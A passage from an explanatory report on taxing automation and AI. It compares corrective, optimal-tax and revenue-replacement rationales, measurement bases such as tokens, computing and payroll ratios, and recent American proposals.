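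They also doubt that workers and firms would agree on the right amount of automation by bargaining, because the lost sales fall on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in it. If four of the seven firms made an agreement, they would automate 0.50 each while the other three stayed at 0.65, which would narrow the wedge but not close it.

### Where the tax revenue could go

The corrective tax cannot pay for a large welfare programme. In the example it raises 0.105 per firm, enough to replace 43 percent of the income that displaced workers still lose. Raising the rate would hardly help, because revenue peaks at 0.106 when the tax is 0.325. Above that rate, firms automate so much less that revenue falls.

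If the government gives the revenue to displaced workers, the correct rate falls, because their higher income reduces the harm. Taxing at 0.21 and paying each displaced worker 0.21 raises η to 0.51, the level at which 0.21 is the correct rate. Firms automate 0.455 of their work, and workers have 0.777 per firm. Owners earn 0.937, slightly less than with no policy, so it is no longer true that both sides gain. For a firm, this tax is the same as compulsory severance of 0.21.

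Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a mix of immediate payments and retraining. Payments work faster, but they may weaken the incentive to retrain. If retraining succeeds, η rises permanently and the tax can shrink over time.

American politicians have suggested spending the revenue from a tax on AI on jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Representative Greg Casar argues that revenue from a tax on AI would grow along with the layoffs AI causes. A corporate tax might raise too little if companies dismissed workers before AI firms made a profit. In an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog, a supporter of taxing AI said that a small basic income for everyone would be "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute.

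Dynan and her co-authors cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. Of the respondents, 39 percent chose a public job for anyone who wanted one and 31 percent chose a universal monthly payment. Dynan and her co-authors think care work would suit a public programme better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s. A public job raises η, and if the work is useful it also reduces the real loss, which a cash payment cannot do.

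In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes saving the revenue until displaced workers need it. That would reduce spending now and increase it later, which suits a boom better than a slump.

Most of these levies would be far below the basic example's corrective tax. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), Weinberg wants a 10 percent surcharge on what AI providers charge for tokens, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested 3 percent of revenue from model use. If AI costs 0.30 per task, these levies would be 0.03 and 0.009 per task. They would barely slow automation, though 0.03 would be close to the correct rate if displaced workers recovered 90 percent of their income.

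In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) now endorses the corrective tax and compares automation's side effects to pollution, a comparison he had rejected in his earlier reply. He would exempt firms from the tax if they shared their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers they replaced.

In the seven-firm example, the dividend would work like severance, while the other two options, a shorter week on full pay and price cuts, would do little. A firm that dismisses a worker and pays the tax still saves 0.40 before integration costs. If it buys the AI but keeps her on full pay, it saves nothing and spends 0.30 more, so it would choose the shorter week only if that made its staff more productive. Prices already fall when firms automate, so firms could claim relief for price cuts they would have made anyway.

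### The instruments side by side

The table applies each policy to the seven-firm example. Owners pay for any programme through a fixed charge, which does not affect demand because they buy nothing from the sector. A plus sign in the last column means the policy raises money.

| Policy | Share of work automated | Total spending on the sector | Workers' income per firm | Budget per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
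| No policy | 0.65 | 11.91 | 0.545 | 0 |
| Automation tax of 0.30, revenue not yet spent | 0.35 | 12.64 | 0.755 | +0.105 |
| Automation tax of 0.21, paid to displaced workers | 0.46 | 12.72 | 0.777 | 0 |
| Wage subsidy of 0.30, kept by employers | 0.35 | 12.64 | 0.755 | −0.195 |
| Wage subsidy of 0.30, passed on as higher pay | 0.63 | 12.35 | 0.671 | −0.111 |
| Payment of 0.10 to every worker, employed or not | 0.65 | 12.26 | 0.645 | −0.100 |
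| Profit tax of 30 percent, revenue not yet spent | 0.65 | 11.91 | 0.545 | +0.283 |
| Workers receive 30 percent of profits | 0.64 | 13.10 | 0.884 | 0 |
| Retraining that raises η to 0.6 | 0.67 | 12.56 | 0.731 | Cost of the training |
| Wage insurance for half of the lost wage | 0.68 | 12.67 | 0.764 | −0.236 |
| Compulsory severance of 0.30 | 0.37 | 12.98 | 0.851 | 0 |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 0.56 | 12.12 | 0.605 | 0 |

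## Robot taxes in optimal tax theory

Economists also make a case for taxing robots based on what a government should tax when it needs revenue or wants to reduce inequality, rather than on lost sales. This case starts from a theorem that seems to rule out taxing machines at all.

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should not tax goods that firms use in production. Economists call this result production efficiency. Suppose a $40 machine can replace a clerk paid $45, and the clerk could produce $45 worth of something else. A $10 tax on the machine protects the clerk's job, but the economy then uses $45 of labour where $40 of machinery would do. If the government wants to help clerks, it can leave the machine untaxed and top up their pay with money from other taxes. The clerk can then be as well off as under the machine tax, with $5 left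 over.

"Enough other taxes" is a demanding condition, because the government must be able to change the take-home pay of each kind of worker separately. It would need to be able to tax an engineer and a clerk at different rates even when both earn $40,000. The theorem also assumes no externalities, so it does not rule out a Pigouvian tax on automation if automation harms others. Anyone who wants to tax robots for a different reason has to explain which better tax the government cannot use.

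### When the government sees only incomes

In practice, income taxes depend on how much people earn and hardly at all on what they do. Suppose a clerk makes $800 a week by working 40 hours at $20 an hour, and an engineer earns $60 an hour. If the government pays a generous top-up to people who make $800 a week, the engineer can work about 13 hours, make the same $800 and collect it too. To prevent this, the government has to keep the top-up small. Economists call such a limit an incentive constraint, and it binds when the government would be more generous without it.

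A robot tax can loosen this constraint. Robots replace clerks and make engineers more productive, so taxing robots raises clerks' pay and lowers engineers' pay. If the wages become $21 and $59, the clerk makes $840 a week, and an engineer now needs more than 14 hours to match her. That makes the short week a little less tempting, so the government can pay a larger top-up.

Firms buy robots until the last one barely pays for itself, so the economy loses almost nothing when a small tax leads them to do without it, while the resulting change in wages affects every clerk and engineer. Higher taxes stop firms from buying robots that are worth more, and at some point the loss outweighs the benefit to clerks.

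The optimal-tax case for taxing robots depends on robots changing one group's pay relative to another's. If one hour of an engineer's work could always replace exactly three hours of a clerk's, a tax on machines would not change the ratio of their wages. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production efficiency is still optimal in that case. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that it may not be optimal when different workers are imperfect substitutes, and most later work on robot taxes builds on his result.

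### A tax for workers who have already chosen an occupation

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, apply this reasoning to an economy where robots keep getting cheaper. They define a robot as any equipment or software that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive. People choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and cannot change it during their four-decade careers. Training for non-routine work is harder for some people than for others.

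The government can give money to people whose routine jobs are losing value, but these transfers make routine work more attractive to the next generation. If it offers future routine workers little, more young people will train for other jobs. Generous transfers therefore make most sense for people who have already chosen routine work. A robot tax makes it easier to be generous to them, so it is useful only while they are still working.

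In the December 2020 manuscript of the paper, the optimal tax is 5.1 percent of a robot's price in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next decade and 0.6 percent in the third. It falls to zero in 2048, by which time everyone who chose an occupation before the policy began has retired. After the 2017 tax reform, existing American taxes on equipment and software were equivalent to a robot tax of about 1.8 percent. The optimal policy would therefore raise the tax on robots by just over three percentage points at first, but by the third decade it would tax them less than the existing system does.

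The robot tax raises welfare by the equivalent of 0.21 percent of consumption, compared with the best income tax alone. This is almost exactly the gain Beraja and Zorzi estimated for a tax that helps displaced workers who cannot borrow. The effects on individuals are larger. Routine workers who chose their occupation before the policy began gain as much as 2.2 percent of consumption, and non-routine workers who did the same lose about as much.

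Faster automation makes the optimal robot tax fade sooner. If robots got cheaper as quickly as computers did between 1995 and 2015, the optimal tax would be 5.7 percent in the first decade but only 0.2 percent in the second. By then, robots would be so useful that discouraging their use would cost a lot. It would also be efficient for routine workers to work fewer hours, so raising their hourly pay would help them less.

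The optimal plan requires the government to commit to giving future routine workers little help, so that young people will train for non-routine work. Under this plan, 88 percent of people starting work in the first decade choose non-routine occupations, compared with 71 percent under existing taxes. Governments would find this commitment hard to keep, because once the rest have chosen routine work, a government that cares about them will want to help them and bring back the robot tax. When Guerreiro and colleagues assume that policy cannot affect how many people choose each occupation, the tax is higher and only gradually approaches zero.

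The model also assumes that robots never become able to do non-routine work, which is why the tax can end after three decades. If AI took over the non-routine jobs that young people had trained for, each generation might include workers who had trained for the wrong jobs, and the case for the tax could return.

In this model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so the concern about lost revenue that led Bill Gates to propose a robot tax in 2017 does not justify one.

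### From wage effects to a tax rate

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how robots and workers fit together. They derive a formula that turns the measured effect of robots on wages into a tax rate. In slightly simplified notation, the tax as a share of the robot's price is

t = average over all workers of τ × (x/R) × εH/(1 + εM) × g

Here τ is the worker's marginal income tax rate, x is her earnings and R is spending on robots per worker. The last term, g, measures how much robots increase inequality, as the percentage by which the wage gap between her and workers paid slightly more widens when the number of robots rises by 1 percent. The two ε terms measure how strongly hours of work respond to pay. εM includes the effect of people becoming richer, and εH excludes it. If both are 0.5, the fraction is one third.

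When wage gaps widen, better-paid people can earn a lower-paid person's income in fewer hours, as the engineer could. To keep people at every income level exactly as well off as before, the government has to adjust the income tax in a way that leads people to work less. It loses the tax on the earnings they give up, and the robot tax charges robot buyers for this loss. Costinot and Werning interpret their tax as Pigouvian, but the harm comes from a change in the distribution of wages, not a fall in spending. If robots changed everyone's wages by the same percentage, g would be zero and so would the tax.

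In the United States in 2007, total earnings were about 245 times spending on robots. With a marginal tax rate of 20 percent and a g of 0.25 percent for everyone, the tax would be

0.20 × 245 × ⅓ × 0.0025 = 0.04

or about 4 percent. Costinot and Werning use real tax rates and the wage effects from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots. Their main estimate is 4.28 percent, and other assumptions give between about 3.8 and 6.4 percent. The journal version has lower figures, from 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* The wage effects come from local comparisons, which can miss national ones.

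These rates do not apply directly to AI because the formula divides by spending on the technology. If AI had the same effect on wage gaps as robots but spending on it were ten times as large relative to earnings, the rate would be a tenth as high. Partly for this reason, Costinot and Werning find that a tax on Chinese imports should be only about 0.07 percent, even though those imports affected relative wages about as much as robots did.

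The optimal tax can also fall while inequality rises, as the abstract of the 2023 journal version highlights. In a simple model economy, firms use more machines as machines get cheaper, and wages become less equal. But each further increase in the number of machines changes wage gaps less than the one before, and the harm is spread over more machines, so the optimal tax per machine falls.

An income tax can do most of this redistribution better than a machine tax. In a numerical example, a government that also chooses the best income tax sets a machine tax between zero and about 5.4 percent, however much it cares about the poor. If the income tax must stay at a flat 27 percent, the best policy ranges from an 11 percent subsidy for machines to a tax of about 126 percent. The rates are extreme because the machine tax has to make up for an income tax that redistributes too much or too little.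 It does this badly, and the gain is far smaller than from correcting the income tax itself.

### When the best policy is a subsidy

Taxing robots reduces inequality only if robots mainly hurt people who earn little. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2018) divides non-routine workers into cognitive workers, such as engineers, and manual workers, such as cleaners. Routine workers, such as machine operators and clerks, earn less than cognitive workers but more than manual workers. A robot tax raises routine workers' pay relative to both other groups, so it narrows the pay gap between routine and cognitive workers but widens the one between routine and manual workers.

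The best policy may therefore be a tax or a subsidy, and the choice can depend on the price of robots. Thuemmel finds that a small tax is best for the United States and brings small gains. As robots get cheaper, inequality rises but the tax and its benefits become negligible.

AI could reverse the argument, because much of the work it does is well paid. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide workers into cognitive and manual, and capital into AI and traditional capital such as machines and buildings. They assume that more AI lowers cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers', and that more traditional capital raises it.

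As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, the government wants to redistribute to manual workers, but it has to keep cognitive workers from cutting their hours to qualify for the transfers. AI makes this easier by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy in this case subsidises AI and taxes traditional capital.

If AI pushes cognitive workers' pay below manual workers' pay, the best policy reverses. The government now wants to help cognitive workers, such as accountants, while keeping better-paid manual workers, such as electricians, from cutting their hours. More AI would widen the pay gap between the two groups, so the government should tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work. Growiec and colleagues add that a basic income would not change these conclusions.

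They describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, but nobody in the model can switch. If workers could, this would be a reasonable sign that manual work had become the better deal. In the proof, AI should be taxed when the binding constraint is the one that keeps manual workers from choosing to earn only as much as a cognitive worker.

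The paper gives no tax rates and no date for the turning point. In the American payroll data through June 2026, the pay of workers exposed to AI had hardly changed relative to other workers' pay. By this argument, governments should not tax AI yet and might even subsidise it.

A tax introduced at the turning point might also be temporary. The model extends an earlier one by Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, in which a tax on equipment is permanent. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that if technology kept improving in that earlier model, the workers whose pay was falling would eventually stop working, and the government would then have no reason to prop up their wages. The same would probably happen to cognitive workers if AI kept improving.

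### A tax system that favours machines

Firms may also automate too much because the government taxes workers more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker will take a job if she can keep $30,000 a year. With taxes at 25.5 percent of what the employer pays, hiring her costs about $40,300. A machine that costs $36,000 and bears almost no tax is cheaper for the firm, but society then uses $36,000 of resources to replace someone who would have done the work for $30,000.

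Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate how much the tax code favours capital over labour. They put the effective tax on American labour at 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the benefits people lose when they find work. The effective tax on the return to software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and the 2017 reform reduced it to 5 percent.

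About half of the fall before 2017 came from rules that let firms deduct more of the cost of equipment straight away. When a firm can deduct the whole cost at once, the tax on its profits no longer discourages the purchase.

In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the optimal tax rates are 18.2 percent for labour and 26.7 percent for capital. A tax does less damage when people respond to it less, and they assume that labour and capital respond about equally, which alone would favour similar rates. But they assume that problems in the labour market already keep employment too low, as if there were an extra 15 percent tax on work, so the government should tax labour less to compensate.

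The table compares possible reforms with the tax system of the 2010s. Welfare is again measured as an equivalent change in consumption.

| Reform | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Employment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.0% | 0 | – | – |
| Correct both taxes | 18.2% | 26.7% | 0 | +4.0% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10.0% | 10.2% | +1.1% | +0.09% |
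| Automation tax and a new capital tax | 25.5% | 8.4% | 12.9% | +1.6% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax and a lower labour tax | 24.9% | 10.0% | 13.1% | +2.0% | +0.18% |

Correcting the two taxes yields roughly four times the welfare gain of an automation tax alone. Once the prices firms pay for labour and machines reflect their real costs, firms have the right incentives to automate, and production efficiency holds again. Adding an automation tax would then only stop useful automation.

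Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax only if politics, or the fear that capital will leave the country, prevents the full reform. An automation tax of 10.2 percent stops firms from automating only those tasks where a machine would cut the cost by 10.2 percent or less, so output falls by just 0.1 percent.

In the fourth row of the table, the government taxes automation and cuts the general tax on capital. The cut makes sense because workers gain when firms use more or better machines for tasks that are already automated. For example, a warehouse with faster conveyor belts may need more drivers. But workers lose when a machine takes over a task they were still doing almost as cheaply, and only the automation tax targets those cases.

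In the model, the tax cuts of the 2000s and 2010s raised employment by about 1 percent, at a cost of roughly $163,000 in revenue per extra job. Using the same revenue to cut labour taxes would have raised employment by 3.6 percent, at about $46,000 per job.

Whether the tax system is biased against labour depends on how much more capital people supply when they keep more of the return. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the share they keep increases the supply of capital by 0.65 percent. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Eric Zwick noted that a study of temporary tax breaks had found responses of 6 to 14 percent. By the paper's formula, the tax system of the 2010s was biased against labour only if the response is below about 2.8 percent. At the lower capital tax since 2017, the threshold is about 6 percent.

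A temporary tax break probably exaggerates the lasting response, since firms hurry to buy equipment before it ends. Studies of European wealth taxes find responses of 0.2 to 0.65 percent over four to eight years, which support the original conclusion. But those studies cover small groups of wealthy people, and another commentator, Lawrence Katz, thought the true figure could exceed 1 percent because capital moves easily between countries. The claim that American taxes favour machines is therefore plausible, but less certain than the precise figures make it seem. The size of this bias is also uncertain, and the gains from reform would be about half as large if capital markets had problems as serious as those in the labour market.

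Zwick also cited evidence that when tax breaks led firms to buy more equipment, employment in the affected areas stayed the same or rose. This is consistent with the paper, in which cutting capital taxes also raises employment, though less than cutting labour taxes does.

Even if taxes were set correctly, there would still be some reasons to discourage automation. Firms would have too strong an incentive to automate jobs that pay rents, like the unionised machine operator's, and a single tax rate on labour cannot correct this. Technology companies may also have devoted too much of their past research to replacing workers, in which case the government could subsidise research that creates new tasks for people.

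### Comparison with a tax for lost demand

None of these results depends on lost consumer demand. In all of these models, the economy can sell whatever it produces, and no firm is hurt when another firm's former employees buy less. Evidence that wage gaps or a biased tax system justify a robot tax is therefore not evidence for the demand externality.

The suggested rates are also much lower than in the main example of the demand argument, where the corrective tax equals the price of the AI. That tax falls to about 14 percent of the price if displaced workers recover 90 percent of their income.

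| Reason for the tax | Rate, as a share of the machine's or AI's cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Older routine workers cannot change occupation | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Three decades |
| Robots widen wage gaps | 1% to 6.4% | While robots widen the gaps, though it may fall as they get cheaper |
| The government taxes labour too heavily | 10% to 13%, only on tasks where machines save little | Until it corrects its other taxes |
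| Lost demand, with 30% of income recovered | 100% | Until displaced workers recover their income |
| Lost demand, with 90% of income recovered | 14% | Until displaced workers recover their income |

Much of the difference comes from the low rate of income recovery in the main example. For the seven insurers, whose workers spend only 2 percent of their wages on insurance, the demand-based tax is 4 percent of the AI's price even if displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income. That is within the range Costinot and Werning calculated for robots, but this is a coincidence because the two taxes measure different things.

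The demand and inequality arguments can even imply opposite policies. Suppose AI replaces a financial analyst who earns $150,000. Other firms lose more sales than if it had replaced a clerk who earns $40,000, unless the analyst saves a much larger share of her pay. The demand argument therefore implies a higher tax on replacing the analyst. But replacing well-paid analysts makes wages more equal, so a government that taxes machines only to reduce inequality would leave this kind of AI untaxed, and might subsidise it.

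## Defining and measuring what is taxed

A corrective tax should rise with the number of tasks a firm moves from people to machines. Firms do not report that number, and a tax office could not check it if they did. The nearest official figure in the United States comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI in any business function. In Chicago Booth Review, Raghuram Rajan notes that as of May 2026, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 20 percent of firms with fewer than 20. A firm that answers yes could be using AI to handle every customer complaint or just to write marketing captions, so a government that wants to tax automation needs a different measure.

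Suppose two companies each have $10 million in annual revenue and employ 100 support staff at $50,000 a year each. Both start spending $400,000 a year on AI tokens, the units of text that a model processes or produces. The first company dismisses 40 people and has AI do their work. The second keeps all 100 and uses AI to help them serve more customers, which raises its revenue to $10.5 million at no other cost. The tax rate in the main seven-firm example is $15,000 for each job replaced, so the first company should pay $600,000 and the second should pay nothing. The table shows what they would pay on other tax bases.

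| What the government taxes | Rate | Company that replaces 40 people | Company that keeps everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs replaced (the ideal) | $15,000 each | $600,000 | $0 |
| Industrial robots | Any rate | $0 | $0 |
| Equipment and AI spending, by refusing the tax deduction | 21% profit tax | $84,000 | $84,000 |
| Tokens | 75% of the bill | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Computing operations | Whatever raises $600,000 in total | $300,000 | $300,000 |
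| Layoffs attributed to AI | $15,000 each | $0 to $600,000 | $0 |
| Payroll below its former share of revenue | 30% of the shortfall | $600,000 | $75,000 |

### Robots and equipment

Industrial robots are fairly easy to count, because sellers issue invoices and customs offices record imports. The usual definition is a reprogrammable arm that moves along at least three axes. A manufacturer could avoid a robot tax by buying a machine built for a single job, which might replace just as many people. The larger problem is that the definition excludes software, so a customer support company that replaced its workers with software would pay nothing.

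A government can also reduce the tax deductions that firms claim for automation equipment. Firms already list their equipment on tax returns, but the government would have to decide which equipment automates work, and firms would describe as much of it as possible as ordinary machinery. Companies that rent AI by the token have no equipment to list, but the government could stop them from deducting their token bills. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, this would cost each support company $84,000. A company making a loss would pay nothing, even if it had replaced many workers.

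### Tokens and computing

AI providers already bill many customers by the token, so they could report the sales and collect the tax. But the bill does not show what the customer used the tokens for. In the example, the company that kept its staff gains only $100,000 from AI, so it would stop using AI if the token tax rose above 25 percent. The company that replaced 40 people saves $2 million in wages for $400,000 of tokens, so it would keep using AI until the tax reached 400 percent. Other numbers could reverse the order, but a token tax has no feature that makes it fall mainly on companies that replace workers.

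The rate is also hard to set. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a fixed charge per token, and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow has included a token tax in a plan to protect workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* repeats the writer Dave Friedman's objection that token prices have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10 percent tax when a million tokens cost $10, but a 2,000 percent tax if the price falls to 5 cents. A percentage tax avoids this problem but raises less revenue per replaced worker as tokens get cheaper.

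Friedman also objects that providers decide what a token is. Two models can divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a provider facing a charge per token could make each token longer.

A tax on computing would be based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations that chips perform. Cloud companies could report this number, since they already record how much computing each customer uses. Firms would respond by using more efficient models, running their own machines or moving the work abroad. The tax would also fall on weather forecasting and the training of AI models that have not yet replaced any workers.

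### Layoffs and payrolls

In 2019 Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, proposed that large companies pay five years of income tax for each job they automated away. This is closer to the tax the theory supports, but it relies on employers to report why they dismissed people. In 2026 many employers attributed job cuts to AI, partly because investors respond well to that explanation. If giving it meant paying $15,000 in tax per job, they would cite weak sales instead.

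A company can shed 40 jobs without any layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The employment gap between young Americans in occupations more and less exposed to automation has come mainly from reduced hiring, so a tax on layoffs would have missed most of it. Taxing all layoffs, whatever the reason, would avoid disputes over whether automation caused them, but it would fall hardest on companies already in trouble.

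The ratio of payroll to revenue is the best measure in the table. Companies already report both figures. At the support company that cut staff, the ratio falls from 50 to 30 percent, so payroll is $2 million lower than the old ratio implies. A 30 percent tax on that shortfall comes to the correct $600,000. The company that kept everyone pays $75,000 because its revenue grew while its payroll did not.

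The ratio works less well outside this example. A company that uses no AI but raises its prices by 10 percent without losing customers would owe $150,000. A new company that relied on AI from the start would have no earlier ratio to compare with, so it would pay nothing even if it took all its customers from companies with large staffs. The company that dismissed 40 people could avoid the tax by buying a cleaning business with $10 million of revenue and $7 million of payroll, because the combined payroll would again be half of revenue.

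### Classifying each use of AI

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the replacement of workers directly. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a record of its owner, task, energy use and output. For each piece of work, a ledger would estimate how much of the value came from people, AI, robots, data and other capital. A classifier would then label the work as replacing people, helping them, creating a new task or taking over a dangerous one. The company's tax rate would start from a base rate, with five possible surcharges and four possible deductions, including one for retraining staff.

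This system could in principle distinguish the two support companies, but it would have to estimate how many hours each company's staff would have worked without AI. Economists with payroll records for millions of Americans still cannot settle that question for whole occupations. A tax authority would need an estimate for every company, every year, that would hold up in court. Syed and colleagues illustrate the design with an example from urban logistics and propose testing it in a simulated economy.

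### The token tax position paper

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a token tax. The tax would be a percentage surcharge on the customer's bill. At a rate of 10 percent, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents for each dollar of tokens it sells. The country where the customer lives would receive the money, even if the model runs elsewhere. Small AI companies would be exempt. The paper also compares the plan with six alternatives.

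| Tax | Auditing | Risk to innovation | Depends on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Easy | Low | Yes |
| FLOP tax | Easy | High | Yes |
| Levy on layoffs caused by automation | Hard | Medium | Yes |
| No deductions for automation | Hard | Medium | Yes |
| Payroll tax reform | Easy | Medium | No |
| Capital gains or wealth tax | Moderate | Medium | No |
| Corporation tax | Easy | High | No |

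The ratings are Irwin and colleagues' own judgments, and the token tax scores best partly because they rate it generously. They expect AI companies to under-report tokens, for example by dividing text differently or by hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The cloud company that runs the model would therefore check the reported count against its own logs. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. But they concede that reliable methods for the log checks and the standard amounts do not yet exist. That leaves only the inspections, which they consider the hardest of the three to write into law.

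Companies that run freely downloadable models on their own machines would escape these checks. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international register. The register would show who could run a large model, but not what they did with it.

Much of the auditing may be unnecessary, because a percentage tax depends on the bill, not the number of tokens. Counting tokens would matter mainly for AI sold by monthly subscription or bundled with other software. Using a percentage also weakens an argument for taxing tokens instead of FLOPs. The argument is that if a provider halves the computing needed to write 1,000 tokens of code, a FLOP tax falls by half even though the code replaces as much human work as before. But if the provider passes the saving on to customers by halving its price, a percentage tax on tokens also falls by half.

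The low rating for innovation risk depends on an exemption for businesses. Only final consumers would pay the tax, so neither support company would owe anything. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend this approach in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, and it fits the principle that governments should not tax what firms use in production. But a tax that exempts every employer cannot discourage employers from replacing staff. Irwin and colleagues also worry that companies that replace workers with AI will pass the tax on to their customers, which could not happen if businesses were fully exempt.

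### Rajan's tax and training credit

Rajan, who used to run India's central bank, wants to tax the AI tokens that businesses use. Business Today's *Raghuram Rajan proposes AI token tax to curb job losses* (2026) reported the idea in August, and he set it out again in Chicago Booth Review in September. His main reason is that an American firm pays Social Security contributions for every worker but not for AI. He thinks firms should adopt AI because it is more productive, not because it is taxed less.

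His token tax has the usual flaw of treating both support companies alike, but the training credit he proposes with it partly corrects this. Suppose the tax is 20 percent, so each company owes $80,000 a year. The credit is $1,500 for each worker trained, paid in three yearly instalments as long as the worker has a job. The company that kept its staff trains all 100, receives $50,000 a year and pays a net $30,000. The company that dismissed 40 people trains the remaining 60, receives $30,000 and pays a net $50,000.

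The second company could also have trained the 40 workers before dismissing them and received the credit for each one who found work elsewhere. This suits the demand argument well, because other firms lose few sales when a displaced worker is soon earning again. The match is imperfect, though, because a bookkeeper who now earns half her old wage counts as fully employed. Rajan limits the credit to additional training, so the tax office would also have to judge which courses a company would have run anyway.

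### Objections to taxing AI

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University survey possible taxes and the objections to them. They support carefully targeted taxes on AI but do not recommend a particular one. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether AI is replacing workers, helping them, or simply contributing to ordinary productivity growth.

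They also warn that firms will restructure to fall outside any definition. If a tax applies to AI bought from an outside supplier, large companies may build their own. If it applies to models above a certain size, developers may stay just below it. If it applies to AI companies, a company may split in two. As one solution, they discuss taxing whatever firms advertise as AI. This could work while the label attracts customers and investors, but it would identify sellers of AI rather than the employers who replace people with it.

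Another option is to tax all the electricity data centres use. Utilities already meter it, and the tax would cover training and in-house models as well as purchased tokens. Faivre and Cen discuss the tax mainly as a way to charge for strain on local grids, which electricity use measures far better than it measures lost jobs.

Some of their objections concern politics and who ends up paying the tax. AI companies have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, while the workers who would benefit are scattered. The companies might also pass the tax on to small businesses and poorer users. A corrective tax discourages an activity by raising its price, so passing the tax on is not in itself a failure, but it is unfair if the people paying have not replaced any workers.

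Faivre and Cen also note that a firm may treat the tax as a fee and continue as before. For automation this is often the right outcome, since a corrective tax is meant to let the most profitable replacements go ahead.

### What governments have done

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, included a robot tax in a proposal for legal and ethical rules on robots. In February 2017 the Parliament called for the rules but rejected the tax.

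South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, and newspapers reported that August that it had introduced the world's first robot tax. If such a credit falls from 5 to 3 percent, a $100,000 machine costs the buyer $97,000 instead of $95,000. The change discourages the purchase as much as a $2,000 tax would, but the state still subsidises automation, because the buyer pays less than the market price.

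In the United States, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University describes many more options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Of these, 25 are taxes on data centres, chips, data, or AI companies and their products, and a small separate group are taxes on employers who automate.

Recent American bills and proposals show a similar pattern:

- On 7 August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill against mass unemployment caused by AI, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It is the bill that Osmonbekov described, with an excise tax on tokens.
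- In late September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, as reported by Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*.
- Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, which would start a public wealth fund.
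- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.
- On 23 October, Senator Ron Wyden announced proposals on wage security and on contributions from data centres, published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax could pass the Senate more easily than other AI legislation because a budget bill needs only a simple majority there. States have acted faster. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity data centres use, and Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives for data centres or attach conditions to them.

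### Changing behaviour or replacing lost revenue

Most of these proposals are meant to raise money rather than to make firms automate less. If a corrective tax persuades a company to keep 40 people, it has worked, even though it raises nothing. A tax meant to replace lost payroll revenue needs the company to keep using AI and paying the tax. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, OpenAI has called for taxes on automated labour that would protect the funding of Social Security and other programmes without slowing the adoption of AI, whereas a corrective tax has to slow adoption to work.

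The aims also imply different tax rates. American employers pay 7.65 percent of most wages in Social Security and Medicare contributions, so the company that dismissed 40 people no longer pays $153,000 a year in contributions. Taxing its tokens at the same 7.65 percent would raise only $30,600. Replacing the $153,000 would take a tax of about 38 percent, and collecting the $600,000 corrective charge would take 150 percent. When Rajan writes of levelling the playing field, he could mean taxing tokens at the same rate as wages or collecting the same sum as before. Either tax would be much lower than the corrective tax in this example.

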